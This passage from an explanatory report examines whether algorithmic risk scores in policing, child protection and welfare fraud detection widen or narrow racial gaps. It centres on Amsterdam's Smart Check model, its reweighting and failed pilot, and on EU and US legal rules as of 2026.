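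A trial in Los Angeles did not find that predictive policing widened racial gaps in arrests. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler report that in 2011–2013 officers received maps drawn by an algorithm on some days and by a human analyst on others, chosen at random. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two types of day. The trial compares the algorithm directly with human decisions, but the analysts' maps may have been biased too, in which case the algorithm reproduced the existing disparity. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, a predictive policing company.

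None of the studies of triage, housing, benefits and child protection described in earlier sections measured a complete feedback loop, which would have required following a model as an agency repeatedly retrained it on decisions it had influenced. The conditions for a loop exist in Allegheny County, which has updated its child protection model several times. The model predicts foster care placements, and its scores affect which families the county investigates and therefore which children it can remove.

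### Racial gaps in child protection

Child protection is an unusually good field for comparing these systems with human decisions, which were far from equal. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that gap, and investigators accounted for the rest.

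Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool. Before the tool, screeners were 6.4 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child, after adjusting for the type of allegation, other details of the report and the risk score. The tool cut that gap by 3.1 points. Several of the 29 screeners with enough cases to compare had very large racial gaps in their decisions before the tool was introduced, and it reduced the differences between screeners.

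The gap in removals narrowed too. Reports involving Black children had been 3.7 points more likely to lead to a child's removal within three months, and this difference fell by 1.9 points. Other changes in the county could have caused the fall, so the researchers used reports of suspected abuse as a comparison group, because state law requires the county to investigate them whatever the score. Relative to this group, the gap fell by 1.7 points, or about half. This estimate is less certain and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

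If the county retrains the model on these later removals, the feedback loop could work in favour of Black families, because the racial gap would be smaller in the new labels than in the old ones. But the tool cannot correct inequality in who gets reported. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, while about half of the reports involve a Black child.

Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) outlines the county's earlier evaluation, which also relied on changes over time rather than a randomised trial. It found a smaller racial gap in opened cases because the county had opened more cases on white families. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against needless child removals, argues that this spreads the harm to more families instead of reducing it.

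The strength of this objection depends on whether the additional families needed attention. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that screeners missed fewer children of either race who later entered foster care. The share of reports that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation also fell by 18% for both races. But among the highest-risk reports, investigations not followed by a foster care placement became more common. Some of those families may have received useful help, while others were investigated for nothing.

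### What the randomised trial found

The trial in *Better Together?* avoids the problem of other changes over time by randomizing households. From November 2020 to March 2022, a large Colorado county randomly chose which households' scores its screening teams could see. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills then used hospital records to see what happened to the 4,681 children.

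Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a combined index of six signs of possible maltreatment improved significantly. The county did not investigate more families overall. Its teams appear to have chosen better by considering the new allegation in light of the family's history rather than simply following the score.

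The evidence on inequality is weaker. Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children without scores. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with scores, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the groups combined, but the researchers later traced it to a software error.

Decisions to investigate changed more clearly. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without access to the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the true effect could be much smaller. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, also leads the wider research programme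 that includes the trial. The Northampton County trial by Baron and colleagues found no sign of wider racial gaps either.

A risk score can also narrow a racial gap while widening the gap between poor families and others. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, compared more than a million child maltreatment investigations in 121 counties before and after the counties adopted risk scores for use during investigations. The rate of confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points among Black children and 1.2 among Hispanic children. The 0.5-point fall among white children could be due to chance, so the evidence for a narrower gap between Black and white children is weak. Among the tenth of children at highest risk, the rate rose by 2.1 points. These children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family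 on public assistance, so the scores probably increased intervention in poor families.

Some effects of these systems may not last. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where staff had risk scores in morning meetings but, because of a technical fault, not in afternoon ones. Staff who could see the scores investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the effect was small and faded.

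### Lasting harm to people wrongly flagged or passed over

Wrongly flagging someone for fraud can do damage that a later correction does not undo. The Dutch childcare scandal left families with ruinous debts, and some lost their homes. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) examines six US systems, including one that made automated fraud decisions from 2013 to 2015. Courts and legislators began reversing the results only in 2017, and the process lasted until 2024. A household that loses its benefit may miss the rent within weeks, and a refund years later will not restore the tenancy. The study therefore grades appeal procedures partly by who bears the losses during the wait, rating them weaker if the claimant does and stronger if the agency suspends the penalty during the review or the state pays for its own mistakes.

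A child protection investigation can also raise a family's later risk scores. The Colorado model drew most of its predictive power from families' past contact with child protection, and 71% of the children in the trial had a family history of such contact. If the model counts an investigation that found nothing, the family will have a higher score the next time somebody reports them. Eiermann's results would fit this pattern. After counties adopted scores, the chance of another confirmed case within a year rose by 1.6 percentage points for investigated Black children and 1.7 for Hispanic children, but hardly changed for white children. Eiermann advises caution because tests using a false adoption date gave some reason to doubt that the scores caused these increases.

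Harm to people a system passes over is harder to see, since agencies seldom keep records of help they did not give. Hospital data can reveal some of it. For example, COVID-19 patients whose oximeter readings failed to show that they needed treatment were more likely to return to hospital within 30 days. Human screeners pass people over too. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

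Some people stop using a system that treats them badly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which non-native speakers stop using a product that works less well for them, and warns that a whole group may disappear from the pool of candidates. The same could happen in an emergency benefit scheme. Suppose 200 members of a minority apply, fraud checks wrongly delay 40 of them, and those 40 do not apply the next year. If the checks treat everyone else as before, the group's recorded error rate falls from 20% to zero, although 40 people in need now get nothing. To detect this, an agency would have to follow people rather than applications, for example by surveying former claimants.

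### Do algorithms reduce human bias or entrench it?

Supporters of risk scores point to the faults of unaided judgement and note that a model applies the same rule to everyone. Erin Dalton of Allegheny County's Department of Human Services told StateScoop that the county's data contain biases, but that its tools help workers make "less biased decisions than gut alone".

Critics reply that the rule may come from the same biased decisions. Lum and Isaac argue that software makes these decisions falsely appear neutral, and that a police chief who once had to justify where officers went can now point to the computer. A Pulitzer Center article reports that advocates fear such tools will reinforce racial disparities if agencies use them with little human control. Systems built for an emergency can also outlast it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* treats New York's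 fraud detection for unemployment insurance as a crisis measure that became permanent.

The critics' case is stronger when many agencies use the same system. Suppose three agencies each wrongly turn away 20% of eligible people. If their mistakes are independent, all three will turn away only 0.8% of eligible people. If they use the same score and threshold, all three will turn away the same 20%. Each agency's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, 25 times as many eligible people get no help from any of them.

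The cases with some comparison to another way of making decisions support both sides.

| System | Compared with | Racial or ethnic gap |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection, Allegheny County | Screeners before the tool | Narrower |
| Child protection, Colorado | Randomly chosen households without visible scores | Narrower in investigations of low-risk children, but few Black children |
| Housing, Allegheny County | The earlier interview score | No clear change in services |
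| Aid in Togo, simulated national programme | Paying everyone in the poorest areas | Narrower |
| Police patrols, Los Angeles | Maps by human analysts | No clear change in arrests |
| Dutch childcare benefits | All supervisory actions by the tax authorities | Much wider in the model's selections |
| Crisis hotline experiment | People without advice | Wider with recommendations from a deliberately biased model |

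The strongest example of a real system widening inequality is the Dutch case, where the model singled out parents of foreign descent far more than the tax authorities' supervisory actions did overall. The comparison is imperfect because the other actions may have served different purposes.

The design of the systems may explain part of the difference. The Dutch model used citizenship as an input, and a high score stopped a family's payments before anyone had examined the case. In Allegheny County and Colorado, the models did not use race, and staff could see the allegation and the family's history before deciding. But the Allegheny tool narrowed the gap most where staff had the least discretion, so human control cannot fully explain the difference. A default decision based on a score can reduce inequality if it makes staff treat similar cases alike, but a biased score can make inequality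 worse.

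## Can a biased system be repaired?

Designers can try to repair a biased system by changing its training data, its label, its threshold or how staff see its output. Most of the evidence that such repairs work comes from stored data, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems public bodies use. In one exception, Amsterdam built a model to screen welfare applications, found that it was biased, corrected it, tried it on real applicants and gave outsiders enough data to check the results.

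### How Smart Check scored applicants

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more incorrect applications, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

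Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds these up, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

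The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. The data also had the problem of selective labels. According to Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

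The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

| First version of Smart Check | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

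Among applicants whose applications were in order, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag non-Dutch applicants as Dutch ones. But its flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation. Both shares are so far above 7% that the data probably resembled past investigations more than ordinary applications.

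The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Which gap to close

The city decided to equalise the second row of the table, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. A needless investigation harms the person investigated, and the city wanted all groups to bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that rate measured how efficient the flags were rather than how they affected vulnerable groups.

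The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate. To calculate the share, an auditor needs to know only how many flags were wrong and how large each group is. For the rate, the auditor must also know how many unflagged applications were correct, which is uncertain if nobody investigates them.

The false positive share can understate the risk to honest applicants. If few people in a group have submitted correct applications, the model can wrongly flag only a few people, even if it flags most of those who applied correctly. In the first version of Smart Check, the false positive share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, while the false positive rate was 70% higher.

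### How reweighting works

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, which means making some records count more than others. Training reduces the model's total error, and mistakes on records with large weights add more to that total, so the model is fitted more closely to those records.

Suppose a city has records of 100 past investigations of people with a Western nationality and 100 of people with a non-Western one. A common method sorts these records by nationality group and by whether the investigation found a problem. Each record's weight is the number of records its category would have if both groups had the same rate of problems, divided by the number it actually has.

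| Past investigations | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the algorithm is less likely to raise scores for inputs that merely indicate a person's nationality. Amsterdam changed the weights of the four kinds of record in the same directions. The designers needed each person's nationality to set the weights, but the finished model did not use it.

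Reweighting leaves any incorrect labels in place. It assumes that the recorded difference between the groups should not influence the model. That is reasonable if caseworkers had judged non-Western applicants too harshly, but if the difference was real, reweighting discards useful information.

In tests on stored data, the method made the false positive shares almost equal between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the city wanted. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

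Other gaps widened. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and this gap grew too. The city's own tests had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular districts.

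### What the theorems allow

The wider gap in false discovery rates was not mathematically necessary. When base rates differ, the impossibility theorems rule out exact equality on certain combinations of measures, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

For example, suppose a better model flagged 40% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's test data, and 35% of its flags were wrong in each group. The two groups would have equal selection rates, false discovery rates and false positive shares (14%). The false positive rates would be 35% for non-Dutch and 26% for Dutch applicants, a gap of about 8 percentage points instead of 18. Some inequality would remain, because the model would miss a larger share of the incorrect applications from non-Dutch people. The city could not have achieved this just by moving the threshold, because the model would have to judge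 Dutch applicants better.

Small differences between groups may also be acceptable. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) showed that many possible models have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. With the base rates in Amsterdam's test data, a model could find half of the incorrect applications in each group, with false positive rates of 11% for Dutch and 13% for non-Dutch applicants. Of the applicants it flagged, 80% of the Dutch and 85% of the non-Dutch would have incorrect applications. For Smart Check, those shares were only 60% and 67%, so it was far from accurate enough. Whether a five-point gap is tolerable also depends on what happens to the people flagged.

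### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often. The city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and about the same share of investigations found a problem as under the caseworkers.

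Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost an estimated €535,000. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, lists it as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, a claim based on the tests before the pilot.

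### Why the repair did not last

The rise in investigations is the easier result to explain. More than half of the cases in the model's training data merited investigation, but the city applied the model to everyone who asked for welfare. If 7% of ordinary applications merit investigation and the first version's error rates for Dutch applicants apply, the model would flag 44% of those applications and 26% of the rest. That is about 27% of all applicants, almost four times as many as caseworkers flagged. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this problem.

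A higher threshold might not have removed the reversed bias. It would have reduced the bias if many Dutch applicants and women had scores just above 0.56, but increased it if most of their scores were much higher. Testing this requires individual scores, which data protection law prevented the city from sharing.

The change in population could also have contributed to the reversal. Reweighting balanced the groups among people the city had previously investigated. If caseworkers had chosen Dutch and non-Dutch people for investigation on different grounds, a correction that suited those records could be too large for ordinary applicants.

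Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. The rate for women is 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.64, so there might be no real difference. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, the result would only just be statistically significant.

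Like the caseworkers' bias, the reversed bias was against women and Dutch nationals. Something in these applicants' files, or in how investigators judged them, may have affected both results, but nobody has tested this.

The audit cannot settle the question. The city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only totals, so the journalists had to trust its figures. When the city repeated parts of the analysis, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report. The journalists found no sign of manipulation, and the conclusions stayed the same. The pilot also lacked a clear comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications.

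A silent trial could have distinguished between these explanations. The city would have scored current applications without acting on the scores, and investigated a random sample from each group. The team could then have measured the true base rates and set the threshold before any flag had consequences.

### Changing the label or the model

Reweighting suits a model whose label is roughly right but whose records are unbalanced. If the label is wrong, replacing it is more effective. Researchers reduced the bias in a care-management algorithm, measured as excess illness among Black patients, by 84% when they stopped predicting cost alone. Amsterdam could have replaced the label "investigation-worthy" with something less subjective, such as whether the investigation changed the amount of benefit, but the records would still have covered only people the city had investigated.

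Fine-tuning made one language model's triage ratings more consistent, though a model trained on nurses' decisions may also learn their biases. Showing a model's output as a flag instead of a recommendation reduces the influence of both good and bad advice.

Adversarial debiasing changes how the model learns. Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, applied it to a model that estimates flood damage in Bangladesh in order to rank places for aid. Their system has three parts. An encoder condenses the data about a place, such as flood depth, poverty and damaged roads, into a set of numbers. A predictor uses these numbers to estimate the damage in dollars, and an adversary uses them to guess which district the place is in. The encoder learns to help the predictor and mislead the adversary by minimising

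total loss = error in predicting damage − λ × error in guessing the district.

If the adversary can no longer identify the district, the predictor cannot rely on it either. The designer sets λ according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up to achieve this.

The data came from the 2022 floods, which affected 7.2 million people and caused $405.5 million in damage. The data covered 87 upazilas (subdistricts) in 11 districts. Yesmin and Akter trained the model on 70 upazilas and tested it on the other 17.

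| λ | Largest gap between districts' average predictions | Variation in damage explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no debiasing) | $6.54 million | 81.1% |
| 0.5 | $4.87 million | 79.6% |
| 1 | $3.82 million | 78.4% |
| 2 | $3.54 million | 76.1% |

At λ = 1, the gap between districts fell by 41.6%, but explained variation also fell by 2.7 percentage points. Doubling λ brought little further improvement.

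A smaller gap between districts is a questionable measure of fairness here, because the floods did not damage every district equally. Sunamganj was 94% under water and suffered $159.6 million of the damage. A model that moves all districts' estimates closer together could understate the needs of the worst-hit one. In this test, the average error for Sunamganj fell from $3.89 million to $2.73 million. But the test covered only 17 upazilas in 11 districts, so a typical district had one or two, which is too few to rely on.

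The loss of accuracy was also uneven. The average error fell by 17% in the Haor, a wetland region, but rose by 36% elsewhere. Yesmin and Akter describe this as intentional redistribution, but their figures for the remaining gap conflict. The text gives equal errors in both regions, while a table gives a difference of $0.67 million. They also do not explain how they obtained values for individual upazilas from sources they describe as covering whole districts.

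Nobody has used Yesmin and Akter's model to distribute aid, and Amsterdam's tests of its own reweighted model on stored data looked just as encouraging. Yesmin and Akter also designed their model to remove differences between districts, not ethnic groups, though they acknowledge that ethnicity, gender and land ownership matter too. The study shows that the technique can be applied to disaster data, but it is weak evidence that minorities would receive fairer help.

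### Simpler rules, random checks and not deploying

An agency could replace a learned model with a short list of rules that everyone can read, but those rules can still be unfair. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a spreadsheet that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades to calculate benefit recipients' risk of fraud. Its indicators included level of education, working as a taxi driver and living in a low-income neighbourhood. Amsterdam had once used this scorecard too. Still, simple rules let a claimant or a judge see that taxi drivers get extra points and ask why, without reconstructing a model.

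Random checks remove bias from the selection itself. If the city investigates a random 7% of applicants, it will on average investigate 7% of both the correct and the incorrect applications in every group. Selection and error rates will therefore be equal across groups whatever the base rates, and only the false discovery rate can differ. But random checks find few problems when problems are rare. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. At that rate, a random 7% of the pilot's 1,600 applications would have contained about three cases of fraud. Random checks are therefore more useful for auditing, or alongside another method, than as the only defence against fraud.

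The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but it also objected to scoring every applicant, which no adjustment to the model could change. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that this scoring was disproportionate and affected applicants' fundamental rights.

The city then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Berkers's criticism is fair, since stopping the model left the caseworkers' bias in place, but the decision to stop was still reasonable. In the pilot, Smart Check led to more people being investigated and was no better at finding problems, so it had no benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination.

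Not deploying a fraud model also frees money for other uses. City council member Elisabeth IJmker suggested hiring people to contact residents personally. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system could be biased too, but a person it wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

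### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act treats systems for benefit decisions, emergency calls and emergency patient triage as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct it. They must also document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

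These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will cover systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified. AI systems covered by EU product safety laws, which can include medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. A welfare office could therefore keep using an old fraud model for several years without meeting these duties. Data protection and equality law already apply, as the Dutch rulings on benefit fraud systems show.

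The same amendment makes it easier to test for bias. The act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to the organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary. The safeguards Orrick lists include trying non-sensitive or synthetic data first and deleting the sensitive data promptly. The new provision does not require anyone to test for bias. For high-risk systems, the duty to look for bias comes from the postponed part of the act.

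In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include clinical algorithms and AI. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. In October 2025, a court struck down the parts of the wider rule that concern gender identity, but a notice from HHS (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. A model that used only proxies for these characteristics could still fall outside the duty to identify tools.

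Disparate-impact rules offer another way to challenge such a model, but the federal government has been withdrawing them. They prohibit practices that harm one group disproportionately without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Many of the biased systems described in earlier sections did not use race, so intent would be hard to prove. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. HHS did the same in July 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the change took effect immediately, without public consultation. It affects child protection agencies as well as hospitals, because HHS funds both.

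The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, so people who suspected a biased algorithm had depended on federal agencies to act. In housing, by contrast, the Court has held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, although HUD, the federal housing department, proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations under the act in January 2026 (HUD, 2026). State laws may also provide protection.

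Even where a legal claim remains possible, a patient or claimant may not know they have one. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) points out that US civil rights enforcement relies largely on individual complaints, while algorithmic bias often appears only in statistics about many people. For Medicaid, it proposes that communities help assess an algorithm's effects and that nurses lead audits of the systems in use.
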